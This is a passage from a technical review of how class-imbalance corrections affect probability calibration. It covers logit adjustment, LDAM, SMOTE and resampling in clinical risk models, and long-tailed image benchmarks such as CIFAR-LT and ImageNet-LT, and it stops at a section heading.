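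Here w_y is a class weight, b_y an additive offset and a_y a multiplicative factor. When every a_y is 1 and every b_y is 0, the loss is weighted cross-entropy. Setting b_y to log π_y gives logit adjustment. An earlier method, the class-dependent temperature loss, uses only the factors a_y and makes them smaller for rare classes.

#### What the vector-scaling loss does to probabilities

With equal weights, the softmax of the adjusted logits, a_y · z_y + b_y, gives the true probabilities under the training mix, just as in logit adjustment. The softmax of the bare logits is less useful because it can differ between solutions with the same loss. Suppose a common class has a factor of 1 and a rare class a factor of 0.5, with no offsets. If both classes are equally probable, their adjusted logits must be equal but can have any value. Bare logits of 0 and 0 give adjusted logits of 0 and 0, while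 bare logits of 2 and 4 give adjusted logits of 2 and 2. Both solutions have the same loss, but the softmax of the bare logits gives the rare class a probability of 50% in the first and 88% in the second.

The bare probabilities therefore depend on the network and its training as well as on the loss. A user who wants calibrated probabilities should compute them from the adjusted logits, then convert them to the required class mix with the prior-shift formula.

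#### Why offsets fade and factors do not

Kini and colleagues introduced the factors because offsets, like weights, can lose their effect. Consider a two-class linear model that separates its training data. Training can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores by a growing number R. For an example that lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is then approximately

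w · exp(b − a · R · m) = exp(log w + b − a · R · m)

As R grows, a · R · m keeps increasing while log w and b stay the same, so in the limit only the factors affect where the boundary lies. The nearest examples of the two classes then have equal values of a · m, so a class with half the factor gets twice the distance. Kini and colleagues prove this for linear models on separable data. Without the factors, the boundary lies equally far from both classes, whatever the weights and offsets.

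An experiment with 100 artificial examples, about 10% of them from the rare class, illustrated the theorem using models with between 5 and 300 features. Once a model had enough features to fit every training example, logit adjustment gave the same balanced error as an ordinary support vector machine. The multiplicative loss gave a lower balanced error, matching that of a support vector machine with a wider margin for the rare class.

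Early in training, however, when all scores are near zero, a rare class's small factor acts like a small weight and shrinks the updates from that class's examples. Offsets can compensate for this. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, a network trained with factors alone fitted about 93% of its training images after 200 passes through the data, and one with both adjustments fitted about 97%. After 300 passes, their balanced accuracies were nearly the same, which is consistent with the theorem.

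The theorem implies that a logit-adjusted model can give nearly the same probabilities with and without its offsets. If training has pushed the logits 30 apart, adding back an offset of 4.6 leaves the probability near 0 or 1. The offsets may also no longer affect the decision boundary, in which case the probabilities computed from the logits alone no longer correspond to a balanced class mix. A researcher can detect this on validation data, as with class weights.

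Ordinary training seems to stop well short of that limit. Kini and colleagues compared the losses on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on versions in which half the classes are equally rare. The table gives balanced accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, half rare | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, half rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
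| Logit adjustment, tuned τ | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Factors only | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

Logit adjustment beat the factors in all four cases, so the offsets still had an effect. The vector-scaling loss came first or tied, but it includes the other two as special cases. Kini and colleagues also tuned each loss on the images they used to score it, which favors the loss with the most settings. They did not measure calibration.

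### A controlled comparison

Sarkar measured calibration error in a small experiment on synthetic data with ten classes. The source population had 6,000 examples. Sarkar thinned the training examples to an imbalance ratio of 30 and kept the validation and test sets approximately balanced. For each loss, Sarkar trained the same small network, with two hidden layers, from five random seeds. The table gives the average results on the balanced test set, with ECE computed from 15 bins.

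| Loss | Balanced accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Balanced Softmax | 0.629 | 1.128 | 0.517 | 0.051 |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 0.628 | 1.158 | 0.514 | 0.058 |
| LDAM | 0.613 | 1.663 | 0.719 | 0.376 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.164 | 2.295 | 0.898 | 0.042 |

The first three rows fit the derivations. Logit adjustment and Balanced Softmax are the same loss, and nearly the same probabilities minimize the loss with class-balanced weights. All three methods should be well calibrated on a balanced test set, and their ECE is low.

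#### Was LDAM overconfident or underconfident?

LDAM was almost as accurate as the first three, at 61.3%, but its ECE was 0.376, seven times that of logit adjustment. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If all the error ran in one direction, LDAM's average confidence was either about 99% (0.613 + 0.376) or about 24% (0.613 − 0.376).

The Brier score and log loss suggest that LDAM's average confidence was 24% rather than 99%, so it was probably underconfident. A model with 99% average confidence and 61% accuracy must assign almost all the probability to its wrong answers. Even if it assigned all the remaining probability to the true class each time, its Brier score would be at least 0.73, slightly above the observed 0.719. If it spread the remainder evenly over the other nine classes, its log loss would be about 2.6, far above the observed 1.663. A model that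 assigned 24% to its first choice on every example and spread the rest evenly would have a log loss of 1.84. LDAM's log loss was somewhat lower, as expected if its confidence varied and plausible runners-up received more probability than the other classes.

A missing scale factor would explain this underconfidence. With ten classes, an input whose features align perfectly with one class and are at right angles to the others gets unscaled logits of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and the softmax gives its class a probability of only 23%. Positive margins alone would not make an ideal model so underconfident, and with a scale of 30 applied to the outputs, it should be overconfident. Sarkar does not state LDAM's scale or margins, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the ECE of 0.376 is due more to how the experiment computed the probabilities than to what the network learned.

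#### Why cross-entropy had the lowest ECE in the table

The network trained with plain cross-entropy had an ECE of 0.042 despite only 16% accuracy. Sarkar points out that a forecast of 10% for every class would have a log loss of 2.303 and a Brier score of 0.9, almost the same as the network's 2.295 and 0.898. The network gave nearly uniform probabilities, and a uniform forecast has an ECE of zero on a balanced test set.

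The difference between the training and test mixes, to which Sarkar attributes the low accuracy, would not by itself make the probabilities uniform. At this imbalance, adding the log class shares back to a model that is well calibrated for a balanced mix raises its log loss on a balanced test by at most about 0.53. A cross-entropy network that had learned as much as the logit-adjusted one should therefore have had a log loss of about 1.66 or lower, not 2.295.

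The stopping rule is a likelier cause. Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest log loss on the approximately balanced validation set. A network trained with cross-entropy may learn the class shares in the training data before it learns to distinguish the classes. Predicting those shares for every input gives a log loss of about 2.83 on balanced data, which is worse than a uniform guess. The rule would then favor a nearly untrained version, and training could end before the loss recovered. The experiment supports the predictions for logit adjustment and class weights, but it provides little evidence about the calibration of a fully trained cross-entropy network.

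## Experiments on data with the natural class mix

The prior-shift formula predicts how far a model trained on rebalanced data will overestimate the rare class's probability on data with the natural class mix. Most experiments that test this prediction come from medicine, where researchers usually resample patients instead of changing the loss.

### Ovarian tumours

van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of papillary structures (small projections) in it. They trained logistic regression models on 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours, and tested them on another 674. One model used the original training data. The others used versions balanced by undersampling, by oversampling or by SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rare class.

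The original training data had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of malignancy by 2,177/518, or 4.2, so the predicted log-odds should be too high by log 4.2, or 1.44. The calibration intercept, which is negative when predicted risks are too high, should therefore be about −1.44.

The table also gives the AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours flagged, and specificity is the share of benign tumours not flagged.

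| Training data | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 50% | 31% | 96% |
| Original | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 19.2% | 71% | 76% |
| Undersampled | 0.79 | −1.50 | 0.85 | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| Oversampled | 0.80 | −1.37 | 0.93 | 50% | 70% | 77% |
| SMOTE | 0.79 | −1.32 | 0.92 | 50% | 69% | 78% |

The results match the prediction. The 95% confidence intervals for all three balanced models include −1.44, and the oversampled model's intercept is 1.43 below that of the original model. The AUC barely changed, as expected, because adding the same constant to every patient's log-odds does not change their ranking.

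Balancing more than doubled the sensitivity at a 50% threshold. But lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had almost the same effect without changing the predicted probabilities.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost if doctors relied on the predictions. Suppose doctors refer every patient whose predicted risk is at least t. The net benefit of the model is then

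net benefit = (true positives − false positives · t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a 30% threshold, for example, the harm of a needless referral counts as 3/7 of the benefit of a correct one. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better. By the prior-shift formula, these models predict 30% when the true risk is about 9%, so doctors would refer many women whose risk is far below the chosen threshold. At a 50% threshold, the rates in the table imply a net benefit of about −0.06 for the undersampled model and 0.03 for the original one.

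### How SMOTE affects probabilities

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, takes an example x_i of the rare class and picks one of its nearest neighbors in that class, x_j, usually from the closest five. It then places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ · (x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

SMOTE dates from 2002, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 34,000 works that cite the original paper.

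Like ordinary oversampling, SMOTE changes the class shares. It also changes the distribution within the rare class, because each new example lies between two existing ones. If x_i and x_j were independent draws from a class with variance σ², the variance of the new examples would be

σ² · E[(1 − λ)² + λ²] = (2/3) · σ²

The variance shrinks less when the neighbors are close together, as they are when the class has many examples and few features. The prior-shift formula cannot correct this shrinkage. If the synthetic examples make the rare class look more compact than it is, the class also seems easier to separate from the others, so the model's predictions should be too extreme, with a calibration slope below 1.

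#### Simulated patients

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also tested the corrections on simulated patients, 1%, 10% or 30% of whom had the disease. They used 3 to 24 predictors and training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, which gave 24 scenarios, and ran each scenario 2,000 times. For ordinary logistic regression, the table compares the predicted intercept with the range of median intercepts across the scenarios.

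| Share with the disease | Predicted intercept | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.82 to −0.84 | −0.83 to −0.85 | −0.69 to −0.71 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.12 to −2.20 | −2.14 to −2.26 | −2.09 to −2.15 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.54 to −5.04 | −4.69 to below −100 | −4.62 to −5.15 |

SMOTE's smaller shift at 30% is probably due to rounding. If the software created one synthetic case for each real minority case, it would double the odds instead of balancing the classes exactly, which would produce a shift of log 2, or 0.69. Three synthetic cases for each real one would quadruple the odds and explain SMOTE's result on the ovarian tumours, where the intercept fell by 1.38, close to log 4 (1.39).

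SMOTE's compact synthetic cases lowered the calibration slope. With 10% prevalence, 5,000 patients and 24 predictors, the median slope was 0.93 without correction, 0.91 with oversampling and 0.79 with SMOTE.

Undersampling harmed the models most when the disease was rare. At 1% prevalence, it reduced a training set of 2,500 patients to about 25 with the disease and 25 without. With 24 predictors, the median AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.59 and the median calibration slope from 0.48 to 0.01. No correction raised the median AUC in any scenario.

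The researchers also recalibrated the models by adding a constant to the log-odds. This brought nearly all the median intercepts close to zero, but it could not change the slopes.

### Machine-learning models

Logistic regression is simpler than many models that hospitals now use. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to six algorithms. Four were logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted decision trees. The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, have undersampling built in. The researchers trained each algorithm without correction and with four kinds of resampling, in 18 simulated scenarios.

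On average, no correction improved calibration, and nearly all led to overestimated risks. At 20% prevalence, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median calibration intercepts of −1.27 and −1.30 even without added resampling. The prior-shift formula gives −1.39 for a balanced training set, so an algorithm that balances the classes internally has much the same effect as resampling the data.

The slopes also changed, especially for flexible models. The table gives the median slopes in a scenario with 2% prevalence, eight predictors and 1,797 training patients, about 36 of whom had the disease.

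| Algorithm | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In this scenario, undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUC from 0.71 to 0.84, but plain logistic regression already had an AUC of 0.84.

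Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration. However, their method only added a constant to the log-odds, which left every slope unchanged. After recalibration, the XGBoost model trained with SMOTE still had a slope of 0.22, so its log-odds were about 4.5 times too spread out. Platt scaling, which also adjusts the slope, could have corrected much of this error, so the conclusion may not hold for other recalibration methods.

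Random forests with oversampling were an exception in the simulations, where they often remained well calibrated. To see whether the results held for real patients, the researchers used records of 34,098 people in intensive care, 17% of whom died within 90 days. They trained the models on 976 patients and tested them on the rest. Every corrected model overestimated the risk of death, including the random forest with oversampling.

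### Larger studies of health records

A 2024 study by Cynthia Yang and colleagues developed 1,566 prediction models on four health databases and validated them externally, according to Intharah and colleagues. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the AUC, and they made the models overestimate risks.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical models on ten datasets totaling 605,842 patients and tested them on the original class mix. Resampling changed the median AUC by at most 0.01 but worsened the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

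The table compares the published intercepts of five of the models with those the prior-shift formula predicts, to check the theory on different kinds of model.

| Task and model | Predicted | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
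| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The sepsis model predicts survival, which is the common outcome, so balancing made its predictions too low and the intercept positive.

Undersampling produced roughly the predicted shift in every row, but oversampling and SMOTE sometimes had a much smaller effect. For death within 48 hours, the Brier score rose from 0.034 to 0.155 with undersampling but only to 0.037 with oversampling. This is probably because flexible models can memorize the training examples, which makes copies of those examples less influential. The sepsis model used only age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes, so it had little chance to memorize individual patients.

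Training on the original class mix did not guarantee good calibration. A model predicting cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 without resampling, about as far from zero as with resampling.

### Tree ensembles

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting, both of which can memorize much of their training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Liu used five public datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70, and ten random seeds. The table gives the average results, with ECE computed from the predicted probability of the rare class.

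| Training method | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.846 |

Liu concludes that SMOTE does little harm to calibration and that undersampling is the main danger. The averages support this for the models tested, but SMOTE can harm calibration more in other models. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.018 to 0.179 for logistic regression and from 0.030 to 0.129 for XGBoost on a dataset with 11% prevalence.

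Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which fit a correction curve to held-out data, cut the ECE of the SMOTE models by more than half. The corrected models were better calibrated than those trained without SMOTE. But Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE helps when both are recalibrated the same way.

#### Why class weights had little effect

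Class weights raised the average ECE by only 0.006. Liu infers that the harm comes from altering the training data and recommends class weights when calibrated probabilities are the goal. But weighting and resampling have the same target in large samples, and class weights produced the full predicted distortion in Caplin and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. The small effect here probably comes from how the trees fit the data.

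A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves. If a leaf has n₊ training examples of the rare class and n₋ of the common one, and each rare example has weight w, the leaf predicts a probability of

w · n₊ / (w · n₊ + n₋)

In a leaf with two rare examples and six common ones, giving the rare class a weight of 3.2 raises its predicted probability from 25% to 52%. But if all the examples in a leaf belong to one class, the probability is 0 or 1 whatever the weight. Liu let the trees in the random forest grow to unlimited depth, so nearly all their leaves would contain a single class. The weights could still affect how a tree divided the examples, but they could hardly change the probabilities in its leaves.

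Copying examples can affect a random forest more than weighting them does. Each tree trains on a random sample that has about a 63% chance of including any given example. If the training data contain several copies of a rare example, nearly every tree trains on at least one, and more trees predict the rare class for similar cases.

The boosted trees had at least 20 examples in each leaf, so this explanation does not apply to them directly. But boosting can also fit the training data closely if it runs for many rounds, and the main experiment used 200. Liu's results for different numbers of rounds suggest that this happened. After 10 rounds, the average ECE was 0.061 without SMOTE and 0.133 with it. After 500 rounds, it was 0.125 without SMOTE and 0.121 with it. SMOTE's effect disappeared as training continued, much as the effect of class weights faded in Byrd and Lipton's neural networks.

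Class weights are therefore not a generally safe alternative to resampling. In *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026) predicted death after cardiac surgery using class weights instead of SMOTE, to improve sensitivity "without distorting the data". In their cohort, 8% of patients died. Class weights leave the patient records unchanged, but if they had their full effect, the model would show doctors a risk of 50% for a patient whose true risk was 8%.

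#### Small samples or a changed class mix

Undersampling had its worst result on the yeast_ml8 dataset, where only 34 of 2,417 examples were in the rare class. The ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this increase to having only about 50 training examples left after undersampling. As a check, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random sample of the same size and got an ECE of 0.397.

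This control cannot separate the effects of sample size and class mix. Drawing a small balanced sample from imbalanced data is essentially undersampling, so both models were trained on few examples with the wrong class mix. A sample of 50 with the natural mix would contain, on average, less than one example of the rare class. A model trained on it would probably predict a risk near zero for every case, and its ECE would be only about 0.014, because the rare class makes up 1.4% of cases. A small sample alone therefore could not explain an ECE of 0.395.

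The changed class mix can explain the calibration error. If a model gives every case a 41% probability of belonging to the rare class and only 1.4% do, its ECE is about 0.396. The small sample probably increased the error by preventing the model from learning to recognize common-class examples. Otherwise, it could have given those examples low rare-class probabilities despite the balanced mix.

Applying the prior-shift formula to the undersampled model would be a better test, because any remaining calibration error could not come from the class shares alone. The formula converts a reported probability of 41% to about 1%, close to the true share. Results on the larger adult census dataset also suggest that sample size is not the whole explanation. Undersampling left about 3,000 training examples there, yet the ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

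#### Why the prior-shift formula failed after SMOTE

Liu also tried to correct the boosted models trained with SMOTE by using the prior-shift formula, but the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On the adult dataset it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression reduced the average to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the formula failed because SMOTE changes the distribution within the rare class, which violates the formula's assumption.

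Training on balanced data may also have shifted the boosted trees' probabilities less than the formula assumes. SMOTE had raised their average ECE by only 0.007, so correcting for a complete change from the natural mix to a balanced one would push the probabilities too low. This can happen without synthetic examples too. In the study by Andersen and colleagues, ordinary oversampling gave the model for death within 48 hours an intercept of −0.91, so the formula's correction of 3.03 would be far too large.

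The formula does not always fail after SMOTE. In logistic regression, SMOTE produced intercepts close to the predicted ones, so the formula would remove most of the error, and what remained would be mainly in the slope. For ordinary over- and undersampling, *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* reports that a correction calculated from the resampling generally improved results for logistic regression and tree-based models. Applying the formula to Liu's boosted models after ordinary oversampling would help separate the two explanations. If it failed there too, changes within the rare class could not be the main reason for the failure.

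### Calibration in the SMOTE literature

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets with six learning algorithms, which gave 636 pairs of dataset and algorithm. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairs by G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, and in 49.7% by AUC. It worsened the Brier score in 470 pairs (74%). With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the decision threshold without resampling gave a better G-mean than SMOTE did.

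Papers that propose variants of SMOTE usually report measures on which SMOTE does well. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies from a curated collection weighted toward influential papers. Of these, 41 used the G-mean and none reported a calibration measure. A search of the full texts for Brier scores, ECE and reliability diagrams found only one study that used any of them, and it used the Brier score inside its algorithm to judge which examples were hard to classify.

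## Experiments and remedies on balanced image test sets

A rebalanced loss can lower ECE, rather than raise it, on the balanced test sets that image researchers use. But calibration errors in the experiments are large even when the loss has the right target, because networks also overfit the few training images in each tail class.

### The benchmarks

Most studies use some or all of these four datasets.

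| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Imbalance ratio | Source of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | about 12,400 | 100 | Researchers discard images |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | about 10,900 | 100 | Researchers discard images |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | about 115,800 | 256 | Researchers discard images |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | about 437,500 | 500 | Some species have more photographs |

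The CIFAR datasets also come in milder versions, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 50. Their balanced test set keeps all 10,000 images. iNaturalist is naturally imbalanced, but researchers test on equal numbers of images per species.

### Class-mix error and overfitting error

A network can be miscalibrated on a balanced test set because its probabilities reflect the class shares in the training set. Offsetting the logits by the logarithms of those shares removes this error. A network can also overfit its training images and become overconfident on new ones. The offsets do not remove this overconfidence, because they shift the logits of every image by the same amounts.

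Overfitting can also make the offsets too weak. Suppose a head class has 100 times as many training images as a tail class, and an image would have a 60% chance of showing the tail class if both were equally common. Under the training mix, the odds of the tail class are 1.5 to 100, so a calibrated network gives it a probability of 1.5%. As a simple model of overfitting, suppose the network multiplies these log-odds by a constant. The table shows the tail class's probability before and after the correction.

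| Log-odds multiplied by | Before the offset | After adding log 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no overfitting) | 1.5% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2% |

Dividing the log-odds by the same constant before adding the offset would give 60% in every row. Real overfitting is less regular, and one constant may not describe all classes.

### Offsets and margins on long-tailed CIFAR

Xu and colleagues trained 32-layer ResNets with their prior-compensated loss. For a balanced test, this loss is the same as logit adjustment because the softmax cancels its constant term, log K, although they argue in their supplement that the term helps distinguish the two. In one comparison on CIFAR-100-LT, the two losses gave accuracies of 43.92% and 43.89%.

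The table gives ECE on the balanced test sets. UniMix is a form of mixup that favors rare classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 10 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.6% | 20.5% | 22.9% | 38.2% |
| Mixup | 6.6% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 32.7% |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 11.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% | 42.2% |
| UniMix | 6.0% | 12.9% | 19.4% | 27.1% |
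| Prior-compensated loss | 5.5% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| UniMix and prior-compensated loss | 4.7% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 23.0% |

The prior-compensated loss lowered ECE in all four settings. As expected, it helped more at an imbalance ratio of 100, where the class proportions in training and test data differ more. But on CIFAR-100 at that ratio, ECE was still 24.3%, even though the loss trains the model toward the correct probabilities for a balanced test set.

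Some of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, the network trained with cross-entropy was 38% accurate and the one trained with the prior-compensated loss was 44% accurate, which implies average confidences of about 77% and 68%. Of the 14-point fall in ECE, about five points came from higher accuracy and nine from lower confidence.

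#### LDAM's overconfidence

LDAM with deferred reweighting had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in three settings and a slightly lower one in the fourth. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, its accuracy was 42.0% and its ECE was 42.2%. The highest of 100 probabilities is always at least 1%, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 41%. Some of the error must therefore come from overconfidence, and the reliability diagrams of Xu and colleagues show that overconfidence dominated.

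This agrees with the derivation for LDAM when the scale factor is applied to the outputs. In Sarkar's experiment, LDAM was probably underconfident, as it would be without the scale factor. Xu and colleagues blame both the margin and the normalization of the features and weights. Their network also used class weights late in training, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the margins.

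The ranking of the losses depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, LDAM scores slightly better than cross-entropy on ACE and TACE but worse on SCE and the Brier score. The Brier scores are 1.07 for LDAM, 0.97 for cross-entropy and 0.79 for the prior-compensated loss. A forecast of 1% for every class would score 0.99, which is better than LDAM, although LDAM's top prediction was correct 42% of the time.

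#### How much of the error comes from the class mix?

Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy on test sets with other class mixes, which allows a rough estimate of how much of cross-entropy's calibration error comes from the change in class mix. A network calibrated for its training mix would have no calibration error on a test set with the same mix. On such a test set, the cross-entropy network trained on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100 had an accuracy of 63.5%. Its average confidence there was probably at least the 77% it had on the balanced test, since networks are usually more confident on head classes. That leaves a gap of at least 13 points, about a third of the 38.2% ECE on the balanced test, so the change in class mix explains much of the error but not all of it.

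In the same experiment, logit adjustment was more accurate when its offsets matched the test set's class mix. On a test set where the rarest training classes were the most common, accuracy was 26.4% with offsets for a balanced mix and 35.4% with offsets based on the test set's own class shares.

### Mixup and UniMix

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, x_i and x_j, and their labels, y_i and y_j:

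x = ξ · x_i + (1 − ξ) · x_j

y = ξ · y_i + (1 − ξ) · y_j

The mixing share ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image blended from 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. A network can always lower its training loss on ordinary labels by becoming more certain of the right class, but certainty about either class raises the loss on a blended label. Mixup therefore discourages extreme confidence.

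UniMix changes how mixup chooses the mixing share and the images. The share of x_i, the image from class i, is usually close to π_j / (π_i + π_j), where π_i and π_j are the fractions of the training set in classes i and j. If one class has 500 images and the other has 5, the image from the smaller class typically makes up about 99% of the blend. Xu and colleagues let the share vary around this value because a fixed share would leave almost no blending at high imbalance.

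UniMix draws the first image at random from the training set, so it usually comes from a head class. It draws the second image's class with probability proportional to π_y^τ. Setting τ to 0 makes all classes equally likely, and setting it to −1 favors rare ones. Accuracy was highest with τ = −1 on CIFAR-10 and τ = 0 on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, UniMix alone lowered ECE by 11 points. Adding it to the prior-compensated loss lowered ECE by only 1.3 points, although accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.5%. The two methods probably overlap, since UniMix makes rare classes more common in the training data and part of its benefit comes from correcting the class mix, which the loss already does.

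Combining image blending with the offsets could overcorrect, as adding full class weights to logit adjustment does. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by using unblended images in the last part of training, when the offsets again match the class mix of the data.

The size of the remaining error is uncertain because another table in the supplement gives an ECE of 3.2% rather than 23.0%, and an accuracy of 47.6% rather than 45.5%, for what appears to be the same combination, with no explanation of the difference.

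### Retraining the classifier

Zhong and colleagues studied two-stage training. The whole network first trains on the long-tailed data. The feature layers then stay fixed while the last layer trains on samples that contain every class equally often. In this second stage, classifier retraining (cRT) learns a new last layer, while learnable weight scaling (LWS) keeps the existing layer and learns one multiplier for each class.

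Balanced sampling fits the second stage to a balanced class mix, so retraining should reduce class-mix error. It does not correct features that the network overfitted in the first stage. The table gives results for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet-LT.

| Method | Accuracy without mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup in stage one | ECE with mixup in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one stage | 45.7% | 13.7% | 8.0% | – |
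| cRT | 50.3% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| LWS | 51.2% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Both retraining methods improved accuracy and calibration. Mixup in the first stage lowered ECE further in every row. For cross-entropy, it barely changed accuracy (45.7% to 45.5%), so the lower ECE must have come from lower confidence. Using mixup again in the second stage helped cRT but hurt LWS.

LWS may have done better without mixup because it adjusts only 1,000 numbers, while cRT adjusts about two million. Balanced sampling repeats the few tail images many times, which gives a flexible classifier more opportunity to memorize them. But the ranking reversed on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, where ECE with mixup in the first stage was 13.8% for cRT and 22.5% for LWS. One possible reason is that changing the class mix requires adding a constant to each logit, which LWS's multipliers cannot do for every image.

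The imbalance ratio alone predicts calibration error poorly. Cross-entropy's ECE was 13.7% on ImageNet-LT, which has a ratio of 256, but 38.2% on CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The networks and training procedures differ, so the comparison cannot identify the cause, but it suggests that the class mix is not the only important factor.

### Label-aware smoothing

Zhong and colleagues designed a second-stage loss, label-aware smoothing, that limits confidence directly. Ordinary training labels give the recorded class a probability of 1. Label-aware smoothing reduces this to 1 − ε_y and divides ε_y equally among the other K − 1 classes. The amount of smoothing, ε_y, depends on the class's number of training images and is greatest for the largest classes.

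For a single training image, the smoothed cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed label. The ratio of the recorded class's probability to that of any other class is then

exp(z_y − z_j) = (1 − ε_y) / (ε_y / (K − 1))

Taking logarithms gives the best gap between the two logits:

z_y − z_j = log [ (K − 1) · (1 − ε_y) / ε_y ]

This gap is finite whenever ε_y is above zero. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, Zhong and colleagues set ε_y to 0.4 for the largest class and 0.1 for the smallest, which gives gaps of 5.0 and 6.8. With ordinary labels, the gap that minimizes the loss is infinite, with or without class weights.

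Zhong and colleagues smooth the labels of head classes more than those of tail classes because the networks' predicted probabilities for head classes were mostly close to 100%. After smoothing, confidence fell on head classes and rose slightly on tail classes.

#### What an ideal model would report

Label-aware smoothing is not a proper loss. For an image with true class probabilities q_y under the balanced mix, an ideal model would report the average of the smoothed labels:

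p_y = (1 − ε_y) · q_y + Σ_(j≠y) q_j · ε_j / (K − 1)

With the settings above, an image that certainly belongs to the largest class would get a predicted probability of 60% for that class, and one that certainly belongs to the smallest would get 90%. An image equally likely to belong to either would get 30% for the largest class and 45% for the smallest, with the rest spread over the other classes. The loss therefore rewards underconfident predictions that favor tail classes.

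As with focal loss, this underconfidence can still improve calibration on new images if it offsets overfitting.

#### Results on CIFAR-100-LT

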